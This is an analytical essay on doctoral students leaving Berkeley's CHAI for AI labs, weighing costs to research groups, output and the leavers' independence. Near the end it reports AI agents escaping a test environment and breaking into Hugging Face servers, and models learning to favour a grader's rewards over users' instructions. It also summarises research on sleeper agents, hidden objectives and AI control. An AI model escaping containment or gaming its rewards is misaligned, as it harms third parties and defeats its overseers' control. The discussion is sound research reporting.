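Jenner's departure in February 2025, after five semesters, shows how long it takes to replace a doctoral student. Berkeley admits doctoral students once a year, and applicants for autumn 2025 had applied the previous autumn. Even a replacement who started in autumn 2025, the earliest opportunity, would not complete a fifth semester until December 2027, when Jenner would have finished his eleventh and, on Berkeley's normal schedule, his doctorate.

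Suppose a student writes two papers in the first five semesters and five papers in the last six. These numbers are invented, but students are usually more productive in the later semesters. The table shows one place in a group, which the adviser always refills at the first opportunity.

| Period | One student leaves after five semesters | The same student finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2022 to December 2024 | First student, early years: 2 papers | First student, early years: 2 papers |
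| Spring 2025 | Empty | First student, later years |
| Autumn 2025 to December 2027 | Replacement, early years: 2 papers | First student, later years: 5 papers, counting spring |
| Spring 2028 | Replacement, later years | Empty |
| Autumn 2028 to December 2030 | Replacement, later years: 5 papers, counting spring | Next student, early years: 2 papers |
| Total by December 2027 | 4 papers | 7 papers |
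| Total by December 2030 | 9 papers | 9 papers |

The group is three papers behind at the end of 2027 but has caught up by the end of 2030. One early departure therefore mostly delays the senior work, if the replacement stays. But the three-paper gap opens again by the end of 2033, because at the end of 2030 the group in the left-hand column has to start again with a new student, while the other group has one who is halfway through.

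If every student leaves after five semesters, the group produces six papers instead of nine by the end of 2030, and eight instead of fourteen by the end of 2033. It also never has a senior student, so the professor or a postdoc has to teach each newcomer from the beginning. The paper counts don't include this extra work. An adviser with ten students can probably cope with one early departure, but an adviser with three, all of whom expect to leave early, would have to run the group quite differently.

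Short stays hurt software most, because other people depend on someone to maintain it. *From Campus to Community Part Two* (Ruff, 2026) gives examples of widely used open-source software that came out of universities. Sage Weil spent years on the storage system Ceph as a graduate student, and the Berkeley labs that produced Spark and Ray, two tools for spreading a computation over many machines, planned five years ahead. Ruff chairs the Linux Foundation's board and has an interest in open software, but the examples support her point that such projects need people who stay. Safety groups also write shared code. For example, one of Gleave's interns helped him provide open-source baselines, the standard implementations that researchers compare new methods against. A student who leaves in the third year might write code like that, but would hardly have time to maintain it and train a successor.

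### CHAI before and after

CHAI lists 20 doctoral students, including Jenner and Treutlein, who have left. Russell advises at least 12 of the 20, alone or with a colleague, so he lost about a sixth of his listed students with their departure. He also works with several postdocs, who can supervise others as soon as they arrive, so losing students disrupts his group less than it would a new professor's.

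The number of new doctoral students at CHAI has fallen, though probably not because of these departures. CHAI (2020) announced six that September. Its list of people shows three who entered in 2021, four in 2022, two in 2023, three in 2024 and one in 2025. The drop to two came before Treutlein left in 2024, and numbers this small vary with funding and with how many professors want a student that year. The list may also omit some recent arrivals, since CHAI is slow to update it.

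CHAI's *Internship Mentor Profiles*, a newer list that was online by June 2026, gives a better idea of who trains people now. The ten mentors include two postdocs, a senior scientist and at least six doctoral students. One of the students began in 2020, one in 2023, two in 2024 and one in autumn 2025. The sixth is a fourth-year student of Emma Pierson, a professor who works on inequality and healthcare.

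None of the seven students whom CHAI lists from the 2021 and 2022 classes is a mentor. The departures explain at most two of these seven absences. Kuba and Kapur stayed at Berkeley and are not mentors either, and the 2021 students may be busy with their dissertations. Before he left, Jenner had helped to supervise one intern on CHAI's list, and Treutlein none. The centre probably lost more of its mentoring when Gleave and Emmons finished, a kind of loss every group has to expect.

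The group lost the mentoring that Jenner and Treutlein might have done later. Gleave stayed for about six years and supervised nine interns. If Jenner had stayed as long and supervised even half as many, he would have taken on three or four more. This is only a rough estimate of the loss, because mentors differ a good deal in how many interns they take.

### Who bears the cost

When a student leaves, the adviser loses more time than money. Most doctoral students at Berkeley depend on their adviser's budget after the first year, so a departure leaves part of that budget unspent. At the pay steps for October 2026, three more years of a half-time research appointment would cost $114,000 to $161,000 before tuition and fees. The adviser can use that money for another student but cannot recover the hours spent training the one who left.

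If the student who ran the experiments leaves before the paper is finished, a co-author may have to learn the code well enough to answer reviewers' questions. The former student will have other work by then and may publish less in general, as the researchers studied by Akcigit and colleagues did after moving to industry.

Newer students lose the person they would have asked for help. They may not notice at first, since another student can answer a question about the computing cluster. The loss matters more when they need someone who has already made the same mistakes on the same problem. But a second-year student who inherits a project may get to lead it sooner than expected, and some will benefit from that.

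CHAI relies on gifts from independent donors who share its aims (Russell, 2023, *Progress Report*). How departures affect these donors depends on what they wanted to fund. Jenner and Treutlein still work on AI safety, which satisfies donors who wanted more people in the field, but those who wanted a strong university centre have paid for part of the training of two company employees.

Jenner and Treutlein held portable fellowships, meaning the funder chooses the student and the money doesn't depend on one professor's grant. Neither the Future of Life Institute nor Open Philanthropy appears to have announced what happened to the remaining years of their awards. A doctoral fellowship normally pays a stipend, tuition or both while the student is enrolled, so the payments would probably stop when the student withdraws. The funder would then keep the unpaid money and could support someone else.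 Russell could not have passed the award to his next student, because the funder had not given it to his group.

A student in this position should ask the funder before resigning, particularly about money already paid for the current term. The student may also want to ask whether the award could resume, since readmission to Berkeley depends partly on how the student will pay for the remaining years.

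### What a group gets back

Good jobs for former students help a group recruit. CHAI puts each former member's current post at the top of their entry, so applicants can see that Shah and Emmons went to Google DeepMind and that Toyer and Watkins went to OpenAI. But Emmons finished his doctorate, and the other three stayed about as long as a doctorate takes. A group can therefore attract applicants this way even if no one leaves in the third year. Some applicants might prefer a professor who doesn't mind early departures, but nobody seems to have asked applicants about this.

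Former students also send people back to the group. Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied at CHAI until 2020 and became a professor at MIT, where he advised Yocum. Yocum then came to CHAI as an intern and later as a doctoral student. Dorsa Sadigh, who received her Berkeley doctorate in 2017, became a professor at Stanford and advised Erdem Biyik, who went on to a postdoc with Russell and Dragan. Both could do this because they were professors, which is very unlikely for someone who doesn't finish a doctorate. Students who leave can still recommend applicants or mentor people outside a university, as Jenner has done through MATS, but they have no doctoral students of their own to send.

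A former student at a lab can offer other things, such as a joint project, an internship or advice on whom to ask for free use of the company's models. Computing credits would help a group a lot if it cannot pay for large experiments. No public record seems to show that Burns, Treutlein or Jenner arranged credits for their old groups, and a company might give them to a well-known Berkeley professor without a former student's help.

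A student who leaves early also frees a place sooner for one of the many able people who want to study AI safety at Berkeley. If the lab job goes well and the replacement finishes, the field gains an extra researcher in exchange for a three-year delay in one group. This is probably an adviser's best argument for being relaxed about a departure. It is weaker if the lab would have hired someone equally good from elsewhere, or if the replacement leaves early too.

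Advisers rarely discuss in public how departures affect their groups. Russell, Steinhardt and Klein do not appear to have said whether they wanted their students to stay or what the departures did to unfinished work. Hoffmann, the Chicago chair, was unusually direct in saying that he saw no reason to make students continue once they could get the job they wanted. But he was defending the student's interests, and a chair with many students can more easily let them leave early than an assistant professor whose tenure case depends on two or three.

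### When the adviser leaves

Advisers may also take jobs elsewhere while their students stay. Anca Dragan is now director of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and is still an associate professor at Berkeley. Jacob Steinhardt, one of Burns's two advisers, founded and runs Transluce, a non-profit that builds open tools for understanding frontier AI systems. He also remains a Berkeley professor, according to MATS's *Jacob Steinhardt*. Jelani Nelson, another Berkeley computer scientist, went on leave to Anthropic in July 2026.

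When a professor takes a job at a lab, the group can be affected more than it would be by losing a student. An adviser can admit another student if one leaves, but a professor who is away most of the week may stop admitting students at all. Current students still need someone to read drafts, write references and approve the dissertation. The professor's new job can also help them, because their adviser then knows what the labs are working on and whom they are hiring.

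Joey Gonzalez of Berkeley told *The Information* in July 2026 that faculty departures had risen sharply that year and that the knock-on effects were much worse than most people realised. In 张's summary, Gonzalez described a cycle in which academics go into industry, learn things they could not have learned at a university and bring them back to their students. He doubted the cycle would last because he expected most colleagues on leave at AI labs to stay there. Jennifer Chayes, the dean of Berkeley's computing college, was more concerned about where departing academics went, arguing that losing top people to labs with closed models weakens the West in open-source AI, where it competes with China.

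Gonzalez and Chayes were talking about professors, so their remarks are not evidence that student departures do the same harm. But Gonzalez's cycle is relevant to students too. A professor who returns from leave could improve a group, and so could a third-year student who comes back knowing how an AI lab runs experiments. If professors with permanent posts seldom return, students, who have only a stipend to come back to, seem even less likely to.

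There are similar worries at Stanford. Sanmi Koyejo left for Meta after one of his doctoral students developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model. It was unclear at the time whether Koyejo would continue to teach. Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's business school, told Business Insider that she worries about losing faculty to AI labs, as reported in The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026).

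Professors have long moved to AI companies. Ruff cites 211 departures of AI faculty between 2004 and 2018. Many companies used to let established academics keep a part-time university post so they could continue to train graduate students. Professors disagree about whether this has become rarer, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025). Bari, a professor at New York University, thinks it has, because companies compete so hard for talent. Dragan's two titles show that such arrangements still exist, but not how many hours each student gets.

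Having two advisers gives students some protection if one leaves. At least five of Russell's twelve students also have another professor as an adviser. One of them, Micah Carroll, had both Dragan and Russell, so he still had an adviser working full time at Berkeley when Dragan went to Google DeepMind. Burns had Klein as well as Steinhardt. A second adviser may know the student's topic less well, but can keep the student funded and enrolled.

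A student who moves to a lab instead may find that the team there doesn't stay together either. Over the past year Google has reassigned most of the original authors on the paper about AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and almost a quarter of the full-time core authors have left the company, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by 爱范儿. Google replied that its science team had widened its work without changing direction. These changes came even though AlphaFold had won its leaders a Nobel Prize two years earlier.

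## Does university safety research lose by the departures?

A university probably loses few papers when one doctoral student leaves for a lab safety team, and the students who stay may get more use out of what that student publishes at the lab. Losing the people could matter more than losing the papers, because some who leave would have become professors who check the labs' work from outside, though that loss would take many years to show.

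The fair comparison is with what would have happened if the student had stayed. In the invented example of an adviser's group, a student who stays produces five papers in three years, and a replacement produces two in the same period. The lab also publishes some of the leaver's new work. If the leaver's publications fall by the 64 percent that Akcigit and colleagues measured after moves to industry, the lab publishes 1.8 of the leaver's papers, and the public gets 3.8 papers instead of five. Outsiders still gain if a lab paper is worth at least 1.7 university papers to them ((5 − 2) / 1.8). If the adviser cannot fill the place, a lab paper must be worth at least 2.8.

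The 64 percent covers employers of every kind, and safety teams may publish more than most. But the lab might have produced much the same papers without the former student, in which case the public gains less from the move.

### Burns at Berkeley, OpenAI and Anthropic

Burns is the best test case because he worked on nearly the same problem before and after he left. At Berkeley, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to read off from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. For each yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, they wrote one statement that answers yes and one that answers no, and recorded the model's activity on both. They subtracted the average activity for all the yes statements from each yes statement, and did the same for the no statements, so that the word "yes" would not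 give the answer away. Then they fitted a probe, a small function that turns the activity into a probability that the statement is true. If *p* is the probability for the yes statement and *q* for the no statement, the probe had to make this sum as small as possible:

(*p* + *q* − 1)² + min(*p*, *q*)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second keeps the probe from giving 0.5 for everything, since it is 0.25 for two answers of 0.5 but only 0.01 for answers of 0.9 and 0.1. The probe is trained without labels showing which statements are true, so it sorts them into two groups without identifying which group is the true one. In the tests, the researchers used whichever assignment scored better.

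Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2 percent of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2 percent, and a probe fitted with the correct answers gave 83.7 percent. These averages leave out a sixth model, which had already trained on most of the questions. When the researchers put wrong answers into the prompt to mislead one model, the model's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but the probe's did not. The researchers came from Berkeley and Peking University, and the models and code were public, so the work did not need a frontier lab.

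Other researchers soon raised doubts. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) appeared a year later and cites earlier critiques such as "Still no lie detector for language models".

By then Burns was at OpenAI. In December 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied what happens when a supervisor is less capable than the model it supervises, as people would be if models overtook them. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do at best. Their measure was the share of the gap that the large model recovered:

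(large model with weak labels − small model) / (large model with correct labels − small model)

If the small model scores 60 percent, and the large model scores 84 percent with weak labels and 90 percent at best, the share of the gap closed is 24/30, or 0.8.

GPT-4, trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, typically recovered about half the gap on standard language tasks. It recovered nearly 80 percent when the training also rewarded it for keeping to its own confident answers. The large models usually recovered only about 10 percent when predicting which of two answers people prefer, a task that companies use to train chatbots.

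A university could have run part of this study. Burns and colleagues point out that the design works with any pair of models, including inexpensive ones, and OpenAI released code for it. But Berkeley didn't have GPT-4 to retrain or the private ChatGPT data behind the 10 percent result, which probably matters most to anyone relying on the method.

OpenAI would probably have done a similar study without Burns, since all twelve authors were at the company and the paper credits ten of them as primary authors. But the paper shares an idea with his Berkeley work, that a model may already contain the right answer and that training only has to draw it out.

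After moving to Anthropic, Burns returned to training without human labels as a co-author of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's method, a model labels its own training examples, starting from a handful of random labels and adding more one at a time. It searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each one from the rest and no two contradict each other. With Llama 3, whose weights are public, the method did as well as training on correct labels in tests of truthfulness and mathematics. It did no better than chance when the researchers counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun, because the model had no way to infer this rule.

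The team then tried the method on Claude 4 Sonnet, using 5,000 comparisons that the model had labelled itself. On average, the resulting assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. Two of the co-authors were at New York University and George Washington University. Either university could have run the Llama experiments, but probably not the Claude one.

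### What others did with the results

Outsiders can use a lab's idea even when they cannot repeat its largest experiment. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) worked out mathematically when a strong model can outperform its weak teacher. The strong model is limited mainly by the teacher's quality and by training so long that it learns the teacher's mistakes. Researchers can check this kind of theory using only small models.

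The Berkeley work was also useful inside a lab. In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the 2023 problem to a team of Claude agents (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). Two of the researchers had spent a week tuning earlier methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap. The agents recovered 97 percent within five days, for about $18,000. Another of the agents' methods, which recovered 93 percent, used the probe that Burns had developed as a student.

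These experiments used two small open models, and the researchers released the code and a test environment, so a university group could repeat them if it had the money. But the researchers also tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system. The method improved the score by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. The researchers suspected that they had not drawn enough information out of the model, rather than that the method could not work. A university group would have had the promising result on small models but no way to find out that it did not carry over to Sonnet 4.

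### Treutlein's research before and after he left

Treutlein's student work shows that university researchers can sometimes study a company's models directly. *Connecting the Dots* (2024), which he co-wrote at Berkeley, tested whether a model can infer a fact that its training documents imply but never state. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on distances between "City 50337" and well-known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. No document named the city, but the model could identify it as Paris and answer questions about its food. In other tasks, models inferred how biased a coin was from the results of individual tosses, or wrote down a mathematical function after seeing only pairs of inputs and outputs.

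The safety concern is that a developer who removes dangerous information from the training data may leave enough hints for the model to reconstruct it. Models did better than the baselines on all five tasks, but not reliably, and smaller models struggled with complicated structures.

The researchers used a paid OpenAI service that lets customers train its models further, and a university can do this kind of research only while OpenAI sells that access. Cost limited their work with GPT-4, which they left out of one task. They repeated another task on Llama 3 and published their code. They came from institutions including Berkeley, the University of Toronto, Northeastern and Anthropic, so Treutlein was already collaborating with Anthropic, which hired him that year.

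At Anthropic he co-wrote *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Academics can also give an open-weight model a hidden goal and see whether others can find it. But they can't easily check whether the same search would work on a model trained with a company's own data and methods, which is a good reason to do the research inside a lab.

| Paper | Lead authors' base | Models | What a university could have run |
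|---|---|---|---|
| *Discovering Latent Knowledge* | Berkeley and Peking University | Six public models | All of it |
| *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | OpenAI | GPT-4 and smaller relatives | The design, on open models |
| *Unsupervised Elicitation* | Anthropic | Llama 3, Claude | The Llama experiments |
| *Connecting the Dots* | Berkeley and Toronto | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3 | All of it, with paid access |

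As students, Burns and Treutlein both did research that a university could carry out in full. After moving to a lab, Burns did some research that a university could not have done. Outsiders probably gained from his move, since the lab published its results and code. But two careers are too few to generalise from, and both men left too early for anyone to know what they would have written in their fourth and fifth years.

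### Company and university shares

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Six universities, including Berkeley and Stanford, had 795 of them, and the three main frontier labs plus Meta and Microsoft had 383. When each institution gets credit only for its share of a paper's authors, the totals are 438 for the universities and 255 for the companies, or about 37 percent from the companies.

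Researchers cite the companies' papers far more than the universities'. Across all generative AI research, OpenAI papers averaged 278 citations and Anthropic papers 131, compared with 24 for Stanford and 23 for Berkeley. To make up for a departure, a lab paper must be as useful as 1.7 university papers. The average lab paper would easily meet that standard if citations measured usefulness, but a few famous papers about widely used models raise the labs' averages, and most papers by students who leave will not be among them.

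The same data allow a rough estimate of one student's share of Berkeley's safety research. Berkeley researchers wrote the equivalent of 421 generative AI papers in those five and a quarter years, or about 80 a year. If 12 percent of them concerned safety, the average for the six universities, that makes just under ten a year, or about 29 over three years. A student who would have written five papers in that time, each with three co-authors, accounts for 1.25 of the 29. That is about 4 percent, before counting anything the student's replacement writes.

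The companies' share looks much smaller at conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019, and classified 2,328 as AI safety. Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 of these, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, so the three labs together had authors on at most a tenth of the safety papers.

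The two counts differ partly because Strauss and colleagues included papers from the labs' own websites, added Meta and Microsoft, and counted only six universities. They also defined safety more broadly, including bias and privacy. A tenth is probably too low, since much of the labs' safety research never goes to a conference. But 37 percent is too high worldwide, since that count leaves out most universities.

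The conference figures also show that the field has grown quickly outside the labs. Safety papers rose from 48 in 2022 to 999 in 2026, not counting the last conference of 2026. Of the 954 papers from 2026 with available text, only 150 had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the project's list, which includes the frontier labs. Many of the other 804 presumably came from universities, though some will have come from companies not on the list. A few departures from Berkeley could not visibly reduce a total growing this quickly.

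The departures could still matter in small subjects, where one doctoral student could write a noticeable share of what universities publish. The count included only nine papers on AI control, which Jenner now works on, and five on "model organisms", models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour. Treutlein's team did this in "Sleeper Agents". Some of the shortage is only apparent, because people in these subjects often publish on blogs and in preprints.

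The labs and universities also work together less than one might expect. *What holds AI safety together?*, by two social science doctoral students, mapped co-authorship on 200 well-known safety papers from 2015 to 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers, but elite universities were more central to the network. Fewer than a tenth of the authors had changed affiliation between papers or held several at once, yet they made up over 60 percent of the best-connected quarter. Most of them had moved in mid-career, not as graduate students going to industry.

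That last finding is a reason to doubt that early leavers will connect the two sides as well as professors do, but the sample is small and the doctoral students chose it by hand. Readers pointed out that mentoring programmes may make universities look more central than they are, since participants may list a university as their affiliation. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which traced how research directions developed, found that Anthropic was the best-connected organisation.

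### Does research change after a move to industry?

Studies of the wider AI field disagree about whether companies or universities produce more original work. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a literature survey, summarises a 2025 study of 143,000 AI researchers by Jurowetzki and colleagues, which found that the longer researchers spent in industry, the less cited, novel and disruptive their papers became. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on. *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia* (2026) also found more novelty at universities, especially in patents, though companies had an advantage in new datasets.

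Liang and colleagues (2024) had earlier come to the opposite conclusion. They found that industry teams' AI papers were more likely to be disruptive and highly cited, according to the summary in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026).

Both findings could be true. Liang and colleagues compared teams, and companies can hire people who already do influential work and give them large budgets. Jurowetzki and colleagues looked at how researchers' work changed with their time in industry. A researcher could become less original after joining a company and still write more influential papers than the average academic. Neither study looks at safety teams separately, and their members may have more freedom to choose basic questions than people who build products.

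Another worry is that company research narrows the range of subjects studied. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites evidence from several studies that AI research, particularly by companies or with them, increasingly concentrates on a few tasks and methods. The three who left Berkeley kept working on much the same subjects, so any narrowing in their case had begun at university.

Technology companies are also publishing less as competition in AI increases, according to Semafor's *Laude Institute ramps efforts to bring more AI research to light* (2025). Strauss and colleagues found signs of a decline between 2023 and 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind. But Berkeley's output of generative AI papers fell too, so company secrecy can't be the whole explanation.

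Secrecy may affect safety research less than other work. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke tried to estimate the labs' priorities from 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. One commenter objected that the labs rarely publish research that improves their best models, though many still publish safety work that would be commercially useful. If so, a student who joins a safety team will probably publish more than one who builds models. But outsiders see only the work a lab chooses to release, which affects how far they can trust it.

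### Does society lose the people who could govern AI?

Frazier and Chandar raise a broader worry about governing AI in *Lawfare*. They call the few companies where expertise is gathering the "Silicon Tower". Counting papers can't show whether they are right, because their concern is who understands the technology and who employs those people.

Strauss and colleagues provide some support. Companies hold the records of how people use their models and where the models fail, and have a financial reason not to publish bad news. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers and 6 percent of the universities' dealt with high-stakes matters such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation, so keeping more researchers on campus would not by itself fill the gap. The students who left were not working on these subjects either. Burns, Treutlein and Jenner studied how models work and how they might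 deceive people, much as the labs' own safety teams do.

Burns's few days at CAISI test the argument better. His expertise was available to the government after all, but he reportedly lost the post partly because he had worked at Anthropic. Someone who had stayed at Berkeley would have known less about the labs' newest models but would not have had that problem.

The usual reply is that safety research matters most at the labs that have the models. The failed test on Claude Sonnet 4 is good evidence for this, since a lab that relied on results from small models might have adopted a method that did not help. The reply will become stronger if labs stop releasing their best systems. According to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most capable internal models could be released safely,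 and that some were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

Universities could not test such models, and only employees and invited evaluators could look for dangerous behaviour. This gives some safety researchers a reason to join a lab. It also makes Frazier and Chandar's worry more pressing, because a government would have few independent people to ask about a model that no outsider had used.

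Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, rejects the reply. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, October 2026) appeals to lab researchers, including some he trained, to leave. He writes that, because he wanted to continue the work he loved, he once told himself that catastrophic risks were remote. Lab employees may well be tempted to reason the same way, though that doesn't show that their safety research is useless.

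Frazier and Chandar's argument is weaker for students who leave in their second or third year than for professors. A third-year student rarely advises a government, and the number of people who study AI safety outside the labs is growing. But too few of them may stay long enough to become senior. A country needs only a few dozen independent experts who understand frontier models well, so losing even a few of the best students each year could matter by the mid-2030s. The effect will depend on how many others stay and whether former lab employees can return to public work.

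### Where universities can still lead

Interpretability is the largest safety subject at the conferences, with 657 papers since 2019, and much of it needs only open-weight models. A group at Berkeley can develop a method on such a model and publish the code, as Burns did, and a lab can then try it on a larger one. The research environment that Anthropic released in 2026 also lets academics start from a problem that a lab has set up. The Claude agents cost $18,000, which is less than half a year's pay at the lowest step for a Berkeley research assistant.

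Theoretical work needs even less. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation of why models can improve without outside supervision, covering the self-labelling method that Burns worked on at Anthropic. Roughly, such methods favour sets of answers that are likely, taken together, under the original model. This helps when what the model learned earlier approximates the truth well. A doctoral student could work on a problem like this without access to a frontier model's weights.

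Universities also clearly lead in studying how AI affects its users. Strauss and colleagues found 53 university papers on misinformation and 8 from companies, with similar ratios in medicine and finance. Universities also study ethics and bias far more than the labs do. But academics lack the companies' usage records. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved researchers limited samples of these records, accredited auditors more, and regulators the power to demand the rest. Without something like this, universities will keep studying harms mainly after they become public.

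Outsiders are also better placed to study the labs themselves. The 2026 count of conference papers and the map of co-authors both used public records, and doctoral students made the map. A company could do the same research, but readers would have more reason to doubt its findings about itself.

Universities need not match the labs' salaries to do any of this. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, published on Schneier on Security, advises them not to try, and argues that science needs a broad range of institutions in which researchers can do well at every level. Academic habits can also get in the way. On the *Scaling Laws* podcast, Frazier, Hurwitz and Chilson (2025) discussed how separate disciplines and poor incentives keep academics from contributing more to AI governance. A computer science student who wants to study how a model affects hospital patients needs to work with a doctor and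 probably a lawyer, and Berkeley and Stanford can find both more easily than most labs can.

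## How independent is the leavers' later work?

A student who moves to a lab safety team can probably choose topics about as freely as before, but now needs permission to publish from the company whose models they test, and usually owns shares in it. Burns, Treutlein and Jenner do not appear to have described how their employers review their papers, so most of the evidence on how much this matters comes from other researchers at the same companies.

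Doctoral students are not fully independent either. Most rely on one professor's funding and good opinion, and many study models that a company could stop them from using. A leaver can be freer than a student in one respect and less free in another, so it helps to look separately at the choice of topic, publication, criticism of the employer, money and the ability to quit.

### Choice of topic

The three Berkeley leavers kept working on much the same subjects after they moved. This is weak evidence of independence, since the labs presumably hired them to work on those subjects. A better test would be whether they could continue that work after the company's priorities changed.

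Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told Goldman that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left by August 2024. OpenAI had dissolved its superalignment team by then. Some of the remaining researchers had moved to other teams and continued with similar projects, but only because their new managers agreed.

A doctoral student needs an adviser who agrees to the research topic. The adviser may have promised a funder particular results, and a student who wants to study something else may have to find another professor with money. A portable fellowship makes changing advisers easier, but some fellowships come from the labs. In December 2023 OpenAI offered graduate students one-year awards of $150,000 for alignment research, half of it as a stipend. A student with such an award doesn't work for OpenAI, but may hope for another award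 or a job there.

Students who test a company's models also depend on it for access, as Treutlein did at Berkeley. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, warn that outsiders who evaluate AI systems lack legal protection, so many don't report the flaws they find, or tell only one of several affected developers. Longpre and Appel want companies to adopt legal terms that protect good-faith research and to pay rewards for reported flaws. Employees can break the company's models on purpose as part of their job, so they are freer than students to investigate, though not to tell anyone outside the company.

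### Permission to publish

Labs review what their researchers want to publish. This review can protect trade secrets and keep dangerous details from people who would misuse them. A company can also use it to withhold or soften findings that make the company look bad.

Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can make machine learning systems fail, gave one of the most detailed accounts. In *Career Update* (2025), he explained why he was leaving Google DeepMind after seven years. He wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder since he joined. He thought research on security flaws should be open by default, and that papers should be free of public relations and legal hedging. He believed DeepMind's leaders did not share these views, though he praised his own managers.

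Carlini wrote that he had managed to publish only by forcing his way through, regardless of the rules, though to outsiders it might have looked easy. A long list of papers is therefore poor evidence that a company reviews papers lightly. Carlini was also well known enough to push, whereas someone two years into a first job, with no doctorate and fewer papers, would probably have given up on some of those papers or never proposed them.

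Carlini finished his doctorate, so he is not a leaver. He was writing about security and privacy research, so his complaints may not apply to the alignment team Jenner had joined the month before.

Carlini went to Anthropic, initially for a year, after talking for more than 20 hours with people there, from co-founders to junior researchers. As he understood it, the company keeps its methods for training models and designing products private but publishes safety research because it does not think companies should compete on safety. He admitted that he had received some special treatment and did not know whether anyone else would get the same assurances. A student with an offer can at least ask who approves papers, how long approval takes and what the team has recently had to leave out of them.

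Kokotajlo gave Goldman a bleaker account of OpenAI. He described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial. Kokotajlo was not a neutral source, having resigned four months earlier over the company's direction, but he and Carlini described similar pressures at different companies.

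Students who stay at the university are clearly in a better position to publish than those who leave for a lab. Universities do not normally check students' papers for possible harm to the university's reputation, and Berkeley and Stanford generally refuse research contracts that would let a sponsor veto publication. An adviser can stall a paper by never finding time to read the draft, and might be tempted to if the results contradict the adviser's earlier work. But professors need publications too, so the adviser usually wants the paper published.

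### Bad news that the labs do publish

Lab safety teams often publish findings that are unflattering to their employers. "Sleeper Agents" showed that safety training can fail, and Burns and his OpenAI co-authors reported that their own method did poorly at predicting people's preferences.

Companies have also let others look for problems in their models. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in simulated high-stakes situations, and OpenAI's o3 came out better aligned than Claude, according to VentureBeat. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores that a grader gives its answers. As training went on, models could increasingly favour what the grader rewarded over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders.

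These papers are good evidence that safety researchers at labs can publish bad news, at least some of the time. But most of the findings concern weaknesses that other developers' models probably share. A paper showing that safety training can fail also supports the public warnings by Anthropic's leaders that AI could be catastrophic. Publishing evidence that a model it is about to release fails its own safety rules would hurt the company much more.

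The number of bad results a company publishes doesn't show how many it held back. Suppose one lab runs 20 safety studies, gets bad results in 8 and publishes everything. Another runs 30, gets bad results in 18 and holds back 10 of those. Both labs have then published 12 reassuring results and 8 bad ones, so a reader can't tell from the counts that 40 percent of the first lab's results were bad, compared with 60 percent of the second's.

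Readers could tell the labs apart if each registered its studies before running them, as medical researchers do with drug trials, or if someone independent saw the unpublished results. University groups also leave studies unpublished, often because the results were dull or the student who ran the study has left. This distorts the published record too, but is less likely to favour one company.

### Criticising the employer

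Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company or disclosing that the agreement existed. After a public outcry, OpenAI removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares. It also released former employees from the old agreements, except those that bound both sides. Burns seems to have left in the months after this change, so he probably never had to choose between his shares and his freedom to criticise.

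Ordinary confidentiality rules still apply, so a former employee may say that the company is reckless but may not publish the internal test results that led them to think so. For current employees, it can be unclear when a frank discussion of safety would breach confidentiality.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, at the start of October 2026. The company had brought in the non-profit METR to investigate an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies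 on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

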